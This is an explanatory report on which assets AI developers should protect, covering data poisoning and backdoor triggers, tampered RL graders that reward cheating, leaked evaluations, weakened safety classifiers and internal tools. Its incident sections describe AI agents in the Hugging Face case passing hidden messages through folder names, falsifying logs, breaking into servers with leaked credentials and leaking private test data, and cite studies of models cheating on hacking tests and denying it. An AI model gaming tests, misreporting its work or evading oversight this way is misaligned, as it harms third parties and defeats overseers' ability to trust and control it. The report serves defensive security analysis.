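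An attacker planting a backdoor has to trade damage against concealment. A trigger that appears in all American software would do enormous damage, but testers would probably find it before release, an objection Banerjee raises to his own scenario. An obscure trigger is much easier to hide but affects only the few places where it appears. Spies could plant the trigger phrase in the software of organisations they have already infiltrated, but the backdoor would then deepen their access to those organisations more than it would give them access to new ones.

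A narrow trigger becomes more dangerous if it unlocks the whole model, because someone with the password could remove every safety rule from a very capable system that everyone else believes to be safe. Banerjee also imagines millions of AI agents running on the same model and exchanging messages, where one agent could pass the trigger phrase to the next. He describes these as quick thoughts that he hasn't fully tested.

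The worst outcomes also depend on AI systems that can do research. Forethought expects data poisoning to become potentially catastrophic once models match human experts at developing AI, because a disloyal model could then shape its successors. It gives several reasons for guarding against poisoning before then. The most practical is that a company may need years to build a tamper-proof record of its training data, and can't create one for a model it has already trained.

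Protection against tampering also requires some protection against theft. The spies in the 2028 scenario succeed because they learn how the data filters work. Thiergart warned in her 2025 talk that leaks of algorithmic secrets expose a company to better-informed sabotage. Forethought suggests that companies may also have to restrict knowledge of their audits, since an attacker who can practise against an audit is much more likely to pass it.

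## The case for guarding training data and RL environments

Banerjee puts training data first because an attacker could hide something in it. Others value it for what it adds to a model. Every developer can collect text from the public web, so companies look for an advantage in material made to order, such as examples written by doctors and lawyers, and in the RL environments where models practise. Much of this material comes from outside suppliers, so even a developer with excellent security can lose it through a break-in at a supplier.

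The people who make this case write mostly about how valuable these assets are, not about their security. Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people at AI developers and environment start-ups for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They concluded that making good tasks and environments had become a key bottleneck, because without them a company risks wasting much of the computing power it uses for reinforcement learning. Foody (2026), the head of the data supplier Mercor, makes a bolder claim in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. He wrote that AI is only as useful as the human expertise behind it, though he was announcing an investment in a company that sells such expertise.

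### What developers pay

Most of the prices below come from Barber and Denain's interviews. The price of an ordinary website copy comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm, which reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of such copies to develop ChatGPT Agent.

| What the developer buys | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website for a model to practise on | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
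| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A supplier's contract | Often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

Total spending is harder to establish. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, from the venture capital firm Wing VC, put Anthropic's spending on coding and computer-use environments much lower, at tens of millions of dollars a year, and projected that it would grow three to five times into 2026. Even a fivefold increase from $90 million would reach only $450 million. The larger figure may have covered more kinds of environment, or Anthropic may never have spent it.

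Suppliers' finances also show how fast the market has grown. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. About 91% of that, or $560 million, came from companies that build foundation models. Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to the experts who do the work. Fleet, a two-year-old start-up that sells only environments, reached a valuation of $750 million, according to *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* (Palazzolo).

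These sums are still small beside the cost of chips. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. The argument for guarding environments therefore depends on how much they improve the use of the developer's other inputs.

### One environment, taken apart

In an environment for fixing a bug in a program, for example, the task is a written instruction, and the model starts with a copy of the program that fails some of its tests. The tools let the model read files, edit them and run commands. When the model has finished, the grader runs the tests and gives a reward, say 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

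The model attempts the task many times, perhaps 64 or 128. SemiAnalysis explains that the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make outputs like the successful ones more likely. If every attempt gets the same score, the algorithm has nothing to compare and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore want tasks that the model solves occasionally but not always.

A thief who stole a large collection of environments would learn which skills the developer is training. Hundreds of new tasks in accounting software, for instance, would suggest that the next model is meant to use such software. Some developers already build environments in-house partly to keep their training priorities confidential, according to Barber and Denain.

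A thief would learn from the graders how the developer defines success, and graders are probably harder to reproduce than the rest of an RL environment. Anyone who has used a spreadsheet program can build a rough copy of it, but writing a grader that a model can't cheat takes many rounds of testing, which a thief would get to skip.

The thief could also train a model on the stolen material, but this would be expensive. Buying 10,000 tasks would cost $2 million to $20 million at the usual prices. The start-up Mechanize estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during RL training, so a thief who stole that many would still have to spend about $24 million to use them all. It would be cheaper to steal records of successful attempts, which SemiAnalysis says developers keep and reuse, and train a model to imitate them. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers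 behind the leaders tend to prefer imitation because large-scale RL is difficult to set up.

### How a rising score can hide a worse model

Someone who alters an environment's grader changes what the model learns. Suppose the bug-fixing model sometimes cheats by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. The grader has a check that gives such attempts a reward of 0. If an attacker removes the check, cheating earns the same reward as a real fix.

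If an honest attempt works 30% of the time and the model initially cheats in 2% of its attempts, the first 1,000 attempts include 20 cheats, which all pass, and 294 real fixes. The developer trains the model on the 314 attempts that passed. If the model then produces cheats in the same proportion as this training data, its share of cheats rises to 20/314, or 6.4%. The table repeats the calculation for later rounds.

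| Round | Cheats per 1,000 attempts | Real fixes | Training score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 294 | 31.4% |
| 2 | 64 | 281 | 34.5% |
| 3 | 185 | 245 | 42.9% |
| 4 | 430 | 171 | 60.1% |
| 5 | 716 | 85 | 80.1% |
| 6 | 894 | 32 | 92.6% |

The score almost triples while real fixes nearly disappear. With the original grader, the cheats would have scored zero and disappeared after the first round. Cheating would spread more slowly in practice, because real training algorithms take smaller steps and a real model would get better at honest fixes. But training would still favor cheating for as long as cheating scored higher.

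An engineer would see little change at first, because removing the check raises the opening score by only two percentage points. After that, the numbers look like those of a successful training run. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A developer that followed this rule would retire the altered task in round 5, when the model was already cheating in seven out of ten attempts. Running a separate test with a sound grader would reveal the problem.

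This example is model sabotage, but an attacker could use the same method to subvert a model by altering the grader to give extra credit to working code with a particular security flaw. A cruder attacker could make the grader fail every attempt, which would waste the computing power spent on the task. Engineers would probably investigate, though, because they treat a pass rate of zero as a sign that a task may be impossible.

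Models already find loopholes in RL environments without an attacker's help, a problem called reward hacking. The people Barber and Denain consulted consistently named it as the most important test of an environment's quality. In one form, a model given an old copy of a program looked up later versions that contained the answer. Developers therefore have good reason to search for loopholes, which would help them catch one planted by an attacker. But they may mistake a planted loophole for an ordinary error and fix it without asking who put it there.

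### Forty minutes in March

The best-documented theft from a supplier of training data began in March 2026, when a criminal group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. The supplier, Mercor, was using LiteLLM. Its customers then included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer wrote in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) that the company's automated build system ran a security scanner called Trivy without specifying which version to use. TeamPCP had already compromised Trivy. The malicious scanner could read LiteLLM's publishing passwords, which were stored in the same environment, and the attackers used them to release two poisoned versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public collection from which programmers download Python software.

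The poisoned versions of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that LiteLLM is usually downloaded 97 million times a month, or about 90,000 times in 40 minutes, though some of those downloads would have been of older versions. The code searched each machine for passwords, cloud credentials and encryption keys, and sent them to the attackers.

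Reports differ on the date of the poisoned release. The Next Web and SecurityWeek's *Mercor Hit by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* put it on 27 March, while Dholakia and Jaff put it at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. The earlier date must be right, because according to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), the malware gave the intruder access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March.

*TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) records that by 1 April Mercor had become the campaign's first victim to officially confirm a breach. Lapsus$, an older extortion gang, said it had taken as much as four terabytes of data. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

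The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' statements, lists the data allegedly stolen from Mercor as 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reported two days after The Next Web's article that Mercor had not validated the total, although The Next Web presents it as Mercor's finding. Mercor's closing statement in June gave no total.

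A later police estimate also gives reason to be careful with Lapsus$'s figure for Mercor. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* reports that Australian police estimated TeamPCP had taken at least 300 gigabytes in its whole campaign against more than 1,000 organisations. That is less than a tenth of what Lapsus$ claimed to have from Mercor alone. The police figure is a minimum, and investigators were still examining seized data, so it does not disprove the claim.

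Even if the four terabytes are real, most of the data concerns Mercor's contractors. AI developers were more worried about what the source code and messages might reveal, such as how the developers select data, what instructions they give its labelers, and which abilities they are working on. No public account establishes how much of this the attackers got.

### Meta leaves, the others stay

In early April Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI kept its projects going while it investigated whether its proprietary training data had been exposed. The Next Web reported that Google was assessing the breach too and that Anthropic had made no public comment. A contractor had already sued Mercor on 1 April over the loss of personal data, claiming that more than 40,000 people were affected.

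Mercor finished its investigation in June. On 25 June, Mercor (2026) said that the attack had exposed sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. It said the impact on customer information was also very limited, because many customers have the experts work on the customers' own platforms instead of Mercor's. It added that all frontier labs had increased their work with the company in recent months.

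Meta, however, said it had ended its work with Mercor after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. This is compatible with Mercor's statement only if Mercor did not count Meta as a frontier lab. Mercor denies the allegations in several lawsuits, which also concern how it monitored contractors and used recordings of their interviews.

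Other customers and investors seem to have been satisfied. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still customers in July, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation before the breach. This is some evidence that the stolen material did Mercor's customers no serious harm, since they had received private reports on what was lost. They may also have stayed because they needed Mercor's experts.

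In August, Australian police charged two men from Perth over alleged membership of TeamPCP (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) describes the group's method as a cycle in which each poisoned tool yields the credentials to poison the next. LiteLLM had announced stricter release controls after March, but hackers got malicious versions of it published again in October, this time with stolen GitHub access tokens (Arghire, 2026, *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*).

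### Did the breach lead to Claude Mythos?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it restricted to selected partners because it considered the model too capable at hacking for wider release. A small group from a private Discord channel got access that same day, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials.

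The group still had to find the model. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that it guessed the location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor. The Mercor material probably helped, but the evidence is thin. All the published accounts go back to Bloomberg's reporting. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the source's story, but those would prove that the group had access to Mythos without showing how the group found it. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment, and said it had no indication that its own systems were affected.

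The group used the model without copying its weights, and reportedly did nothing harmful with it. It apparently got a clue from the Mercor leak about where Anthropic keeps things, rather than a dataset or a grader. A security team that judged the supplier's files only by their value for training would have missed this use.

### Which data needs the most protection

Training data ranges from public web pages to private conversations, and the priorities for protecting it differ between theft and tampering. In the table, 1 is the highest priority.

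| Kind of data | Theft | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Environments with their graders | 2: they expose training priorities and scoring methods | 1: an altered grader affects every attempt it scores |
| Expert-written data | 3: costly, but rivals can hire similar experts | 2: it has a strong influence late in training |
| User data | 1: people cannot take back their private information | 3: outsiders can submit it, but each supplies little |
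| Public web text | 5: anyone can collect it | 4: anyone can add to it, but later training may weaken the effect |
| Licensed data | 4: rivals can often buy the same material | 5: it comes in fixed batches from known sellers |

This ranking puts user data first for protection from theft because it places harm to the public above harm to the company. Customers tell chatbots about their health, their legal problems and their employers' plans. A company that cared only about its lead over rivals would put RL environments first.

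The ranking for tampering is less certain. Public web text is by far the easiest data to poison, so a developer with poor filters should rank it higher.

### What rivals could buy anyway

Much of this material loses value quickly. A model learns nothing more from a task it has mastered, and interviewees told Barber and Denain that demand was moving from mathematics towards office work and longer projects. But a task too easy for the leading developer may be the right difficulty for one a year behind. SemiAnalysis notes that developers reuse environments for later models, so a copied application can stay useful longer than the tasks first written for it.

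A more serious objection is that suppliers work for competing developers. A developer that buys non-exclusive tasks, at a quarter or a fifth of the exclusive price, has already accepted that its rivals may train on them. Foody says that frontier developers and other businesses draw on the same experts, evaluation methods and training infrastructure, and that Mercor uses what it learns from one group to serve the other. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that the company also hopes to win Chinese model developers as clients. Spending heavily to keep a dataset from a foreign rival makes little sense if that rival can hire the same supplier to make a similar one.

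A rival without access to the supplier could still rebuild much of the material. It can get its own copy of a website for $20,000. Quality is the main obstacle, since one researcher told Barber and Denain that many such copies are too buggy to be useful. The secrets most worth protecting are therefore the graders, the exclusive work and the overall plan of what to train, which together make up a small part of the files.

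None of these objections applies to tampering. An old, widely sold environment that nobody would bother to steal could still teach a model to cheat, and its wide use would expose more developers. If an attacker removed the check from the bug-fixing environment before a supplier sold it to four developers, all four would train their models on the same flaw.

The intruder at Mercor had access to some of its systems for up to six days. Mercor has publicly described data that the intruder downloaded, but has not publicly said whether anyone checked for data the intruder had changed. An extortion gang has little reason to alter a grader quietly, but a state might. Such an attacker would need to understand the grader and hide the change, and could not reach work that customers keep on their own platforms.

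Before training, a developer can run each grader on attempts already known to be good, bad or dishonest. This is a better defence than scanning for poisoned text, because a check missing from a grader leaves no suspicious text to find. Comparing hashes with another customer would not help if both had received the altered version.

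## The case for guarding evaluations and safety classifiers

Even if nobody has interfered with training, a developer still relies largely on held-out evaluations to decide whether a model is safe to release, and on safety classifiers to block dangerous requests after release. Neither is worth much to a rival. At $2,000 each, the top of the usual price range for training tasks, 200 test scenarios would cost $400,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. But a developer may release a dangerous model if it trusts a false test result, and may unknowingly help someone build a weapon if its classifier has stopped working.

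The evidence for this view comes mostly from evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and METR, a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do and how they behave. Both are concerned with whether test results are reliable, not with which assets to protect first, so the argument for giving tests priority is inferred from their findings. Developers accept part of this argument. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes independent tests as additional evidence for claims about critical abilities and safeguards. Anthropic's advice to the industry covers AI systems that might manipulate the evidence about their own safety.

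### How a test gets into the training data

A test can leak without being stolen. Someone who has seen the questions might quote a few on a forum, or a programmer might upload the whole set to a public code repository. A web crawler then collects the page along with billions of others, and the next model trains on it.

Questions can also leak through the developer's own systems. When an outside evaluator tests a model over the internet, every question passes through the developer's servers, and the logs could later become training data. Test makers often put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. This doesn't work if someone copies the questions without the string.

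The programming test SWE-bench Verified was never really secret, because its problems came from public software projects that also contained the solutions. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, scores increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen in training. OpenAI stopped reporting these scores and recommended a different test while it built new ones.

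### False alarms and false comfort

The harm from a leaked test depends on what it measures. Suppose a test of dangerous ability asks how to fix failed laboratory experiments on viruses. A model that has memorised the answers will score above its real ability, so the developer will overestimate the danger. The developer may then delay the release or add unnecessary safeguards, which is expensive but fairly safe.

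A leaked evaluation can also make a developer less cautious than it should be. A model that recognises the test might deliberately do badly if it has learned that high scores lead to restrictions. A developer that knows about the leak might dismiss an accurate high score.

A leaked test of conduct is more likely to make a model look safer than it is. A test might contain 200 scenarios that tempt a model to break its rules, for example by hiding a mistake from its user. Normally, the model would break its rules in 20 of them, or 10%. But if it had seen the test in training, it might recognise 120 of the scenarios and behave well in all of those. It would then break its rules in only 8 of the remaining 80, and the developer would report a violation rate of 4% across the 200 scenarios.

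The measured violation rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of scenarios the model doesn't recognise, provided that recognised and unrecognised scenarios would otherwise produce violations equally often. If the true rate were 10% and the model recognised 90% of the scenarios, the measured rate would be 1%. Using more scenarios from the leaked set would only make the wrong number look more precise. A fresh set of 200 would produce about 20 violations and could reveal the problem.

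Tampering can push a score in either direction, even if the questions stay secret. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous hacking task in 10% of its attempts. If the evaluators allow ten independent attempts, it will succeed at least once about 65% of the time. An insider who wants an early release could reduce the number of attempts to one, which would make the model look far less dangerous. A rival who wants to delay the release could alter the grader so that it counts some failures as successes.

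### Hugging Face, July 2026

The best-documented attack on an evaluation came from the models being tested. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an AI agent is given software with a known flaw and must retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some of these were unintentionally impossible. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. Most of the activity came from the research model.

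Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signals that the company missed or failed to act on. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages that they could all reach. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

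On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found a new way to leave messages in the store, by writing them into folder names. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

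Within hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task without breaking into anything. But some had read the paper describing the test and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. One of them posted, "PAPER SAYS FLAG CAPTURE NECESSARY NOT SUFFICIENT". The agents spent days trying to fool this check, but OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't have one, so they could have passed by just submitting their flags.

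The agents tried to replace the target software with an easier version, falsify the record of their own actions, and interfere with the scoring. METR examined roughly 1,300 records and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them. All the falsifications it found were small tests. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the record showed "SPOOFTEST".

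This work led to the break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The agents broke in to look for records of other ExploitGym runs that could show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found 14 users' login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. By the next day, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack, although many had written in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned task.

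The agents eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents only on 20 July.

Accounts of the motive have changed. According to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*, OpenAI said in July that the models were after the test's solutions. METR concluded that the models seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. In August OpenAI still called the search for solutions a primary cause, but agreed that many agents had continued the attack because of the imagined check.

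METR's conclusion is based on what the agents wrote in their reasoning and messages. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI systems to read the records, and could not question the main model. Even so, the agents already had the flags, which is good evidence that they needed something other than answers. A developer that protected only its answer keys would have left the agents' main target exposed.

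The agents also attacked OpenAI itself. From 9 July, agents in one test run tried to put their own software in a shared store under the name of a trusted part of CyberGym, a related test. They succeeded, so later tests could have loaded the false version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did. On 19 July, agents gained full control of a research cluster and reached stored credentials. Five agents also changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code that day, according to an OpenAI account that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November. METR's investigation did not cover these later events.

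Agents also leaked secret test material. One agent copied a private CyberGym archive, encrypted it and uploaded it in five parts to a public dataset. GPT-5.6 Sol agents put some private evaluation data in a public dataset as well. Developers collect training data from Hugging Face, so a future model could be trained on material left there.

According to OpenAI, the agents' efforts did not improve their scores, but the company still had to shut down the research model and withdraw ExploitGym from use. It called the incident a "warning shot". The case shows that an AI agent can target a grader in preference to model weights, and that a test can be a target even when no outsider wants it. It doesn't show how often ordinary products would behave this way, because the main model was unusually persistent and ran with reduced safeguards.

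### How often models cheat

Less dramatic cheating is common. On 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, AISI published results for five models on hacking tasks. It defined cheating as any attempt to reach the goal by going beyond the task or breaking the test's rules, such as searching the internet for a published solution or probing the test software for answers.

All five models cheated. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report on the study, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. In one run, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model kept looking for a way to complete it, and wrote code that contacted internet services outside AISI's systems and set off a security alarm. AISI said this caused no damage.

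Asking the models afterwards whether they had cheated was little help, because most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Reading their reasoning did not reveal every case either, so AISI has people check the records before it publishes a score. It also cautions that cheating does not imply a humanlike intent to deceive.

These figures count attempts, and many attempts fail. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much cheating changes the final score. Kouremetis's company, Dreadnode, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some models' scores were as much as five times too high.

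NIST had earlier found cheating in 0.3% of the records from another hacking test. Kouremetis's figure, that 37.1% of passes involved cheating, isn't directly comparable because it leaves out failed runs. Cheated passes make up about 15% of all runs, which is still around 50 times NIST's figure. The two studies used different models and methods, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that cheating became 50 times as common.

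Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Models also searched the web less and probed the test's infrastructure more, a kind of cheating that a security team would miss if it only blocked internet access.

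In these tests, cheating mostly made the models look more dangerous than they were. A regulator might accept that error, but it would badly mislead a company choosing a model for defensive security work. Cheating could also make a model look safer than it is if the test measures behavior and the model obtains details of how the grader works.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports a finding that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This weakens the argument for treating the model under test as a likely attacker, but it doesn't reduce the risk from human insiders. A low cheating rate is also only as reliable as the audit that measured it.

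### Between the customer and the model

Safety classifiers usually run on the developer's servers. One may screen the customer's request before the model answers, and another may screen the answer as the model writes it and stop it partway. Each estimates how likely the text is to be dangerous, for instance by giving real help with a biological weapon. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system blocks the exchange or sends it for further checks. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous requests but also flags more harmless ones, such as questions from biology students.

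Someone who steals a safety classifier can do most of the work of finding its weaknesses before the developer sees anything. A customer who looks for them through the public product leaves a trail of blocked requests, and the developer can close the account. The training examples may be even more sensitive than the classifier, because they show what the developer considers dangerous and may contain some of the hazardous information the classifier is meant to block.

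Someone who steals a safety classifier still has to use the developer's model, where other monitors may detect the misuse. The developer can also retrain the classifier if it discovers the theft, although a replacement trained on the same examples may have some of the same weaknesses.

Tampering is worse because it affects every conversation at once, and people who had no part in the attack can take advantage of it. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. The table shows what might happen if someone quietly raised the threshold.

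| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conversations blocked | 950 (95%) | 600 (60%) |
| Dangerous conversations missed | 50 | 400 |
| Harmless conversations blocked | About 10,000 (0.1%) | About 8,000 (0.08%) |
| Total blocked | About 10,950 | About 8,600 |

Eight times as many dangerous conversations get through. But the company's engineers don't know which conversations are truly dangerous, so they see only that total blocks have fallen by about a fifth. Customers also complain less about mistaken refusals, so the change could easily look like an improvement.

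Switching the classifier off altogether would be easier to notice, since blocks would fall to zero. A company might still miss it if the change affected only one product or group of accounts.

A good defence is to regularly send the live system a set of requests it should block. If it normally blocks 190 out of 200 and suddenly blocks only 120, something has changed. The company must keep these requests secret for the same reason as any other test. It should also record the approved threshold and the hash of the classifier's file, because someone can change the threshold without touching the file.

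Developers need to be able to turn classifiers off for legitimate reasons. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without them to measure everything its models could do, since a classifier would have blocked some of the hacking. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. Staff who can run a model without its classifiers therefore have access that an attacker would value, even if they can't copy the weights.

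### Secret tests and public trust

The public can't check a test it can't see. OpenAI's o3 model had done well on FrontierMath, a secret mathematics test, but in January 2025 critics attacked the company after learning that it had funded the test and had access to many of the problems, as Meyer (2025) recounts in *Manipulative and disgraceful*. The score lost some of its credibility even without proof that OpenAI had trained on the questions.

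One option is for an independent body, such as AISI or METR, to write the test, keep it secret even from the developer, and report the score without publishing the questions. This works only if the evaluators have enough access and influence. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* argues that government testing is of limited use when the evaluators can't verify that a model is safe and the company doesn't have to listen to them, and that companies are still in effect evaluating themselves.

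Sharing tests and models with outsiders also gives them more places to leak from. The group that got into Claude Mythos Preview used the credentials of someone who worked for an evaluation contractor. Outside evaluators can cause security problems by accident too. OpenAI says that in August 2026 AISI told it of 19 occasions when models had gone beyond the scope of a hacking test that began on 25 July. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models.

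A developer could keep its test questions private and still get some of the benefits of openness by publishing a hash of the test files and settings before it tests a model. An auditor with access to the files could later confirm that the developer had used the version it committed to, with no change to the questions or the number of attempts. The hash would not show that the test was good or that the model had never seen it.

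### What it costs to start again

The best argument for ranking these assets below model weights is that a developer can replace them. It can write new questions or train another classifier, but it can't recall a stolen model. Tests can also become too easy without any leak. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, December 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models had beaten the most difficult simulated network AISI had built. AISI will need a harder one even if it kept every detail secret, so spending heavily to protect the old one for years would make little sense.

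A good test is still harder to replace than its price suggests. ExploitGym includes impossible tasks because it can be hard to tell whether a software flaw can give an attacker a way in. A new test of biological knowledge needs scarce experts to write the questions, check the answers and measure how well people do on them. Until they finish, the developer may have to choose between delaying a model and releasing it with weaker evidence. It also can't compare the model with earlier ones unless it runs them all on the new test.

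Keeping part of the test in reserve reduces this harm. A developer with 400 scenarios could use 200 during development and save the rest for the decision to release. If the model broke its rules in 4% of the scenarios used during development and 10% of the reserved ones, the developer would have good reason to suspect a leak. The reserved scenarios have to be on a separate system with separate access, or one intruder could take both halves.

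A developer will also replace a test or classifier only if somebody notices that it has failed. In the example of the leaked conduct test, the developer sees a reassuring 4% and has no reason to commission new scenarios. If it publishes the model's weights because of that result, it can't get them back even if a better test reveals the mistake six months later.

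## The case for guarding internal tools and credentials first

To copy a model's weights or alter a test, an attacker first needs access to the system that holds them. Attackers often get in through something ordinary, such as a stolen password or an account in the company chat. Many security engineers therefore rank an asset by what an attacker could reach from it, which puts a developer's internal tools near the top of the list, even though few thieves would pay much for their contents.

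NIST used similar reasoning when it told US agencies to protect passwords as carefully as the most sensitive information on the system. RAND has also moved somewhat in this direction. Its 2024 report called model weights the crown jewels, but two years later Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that a company whose ideas are easily shared might not be able to rely on protecting "just a few crown jewels".

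### What each tool opens

| Tool | What a thief could learn | What someone could do by altering it |
|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Training methods, and any passwords left in the code | Put a flaw into every program that uses the code |
| Build system, which turns code into finished programs | Usually little beyond the code itself | Change a program after engineers have reviewed its code |
| Stored credentials | Whatever the credentials open | Lock out staff or give an account new rights |
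| Training and deployment controls | Settings and schedules | Swap the data, the grader or the weights |
| Monitors and logs | What the company watches for, and secrets that staff have typed | Hide any other attack |
| Coding agents | Everything the agent can read | Make changes with the agent's permissions |

The build system is the easiest of these to overlook. Engineers review source code, but computers run the program that the build system makes from it. An attacker who controls the build system can change the program without touching the reviewed code. The attackers who poisoned LiteLLM got in through its build system.

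### Six systems and their links

Engineers can work out an asset's reach by drawing a dependency graph, a map with an arrow from each system to every system it can change. Suppose a developer has six systems. The build server makes the training program, which writes the model weights. A deployment tool puts the finished weights on the servers that customers use, and can replace the weights there. Somebody once pasted the build server's password into the company chat. The payroll system has no link to any of the others.

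The developer first scores each system from 0 to 10 for the harm an attacker could do with its contents alone. The developer then gives each system the highest score among that system and all the systems an attacker could reach from it.

| System | Score for contents | What it leads to | Score by reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 10 | Nothing further | 10 |
| Training program | 7 | Weights | 10 |
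| Deployment tool | 1 | Weights | 10 |
| Build server | 1 | Training program, then weights | 10 |
| Company chat | 3 | Build server, training program, then weights | 10 |
| Payroll | 3 | Nothing | 3 |

The build server holds less sensitive data than the payroll system, but it ranks level with the model weights in how much an attacker could affect through it, because whoever controls the server can change the program that produces the weights.

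This method can't settle whether weights matter more than ideas or data, because the developer has to score those assets first. But the build server's rank hardly depends on which asset scores highest. If the developer scored its training methods 10 and its weights only 7, the build server would still score 10. People who disagree about which asset is most valuable can therefore agree to protect the systems that give access to all of them.

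Theft needs to be mapped separately from tampering, because permission to read a system is different from permission to change it. Someone who steals a copy of the training program can study it, but can't use the copy to alter the developer's weights.

### Claude Code's source, published by mistake

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic mistakenly included a source map in an update to Claude Code, its coding agent. Engineers use source maps to translate a compressed program back into readable code. According to the security company Trend Micro, the 59.8-megabyte file contained the complete original source. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) instead describes the file as pointing to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. Either way, anyone could read about half a million lines of code in some 1,900 files.

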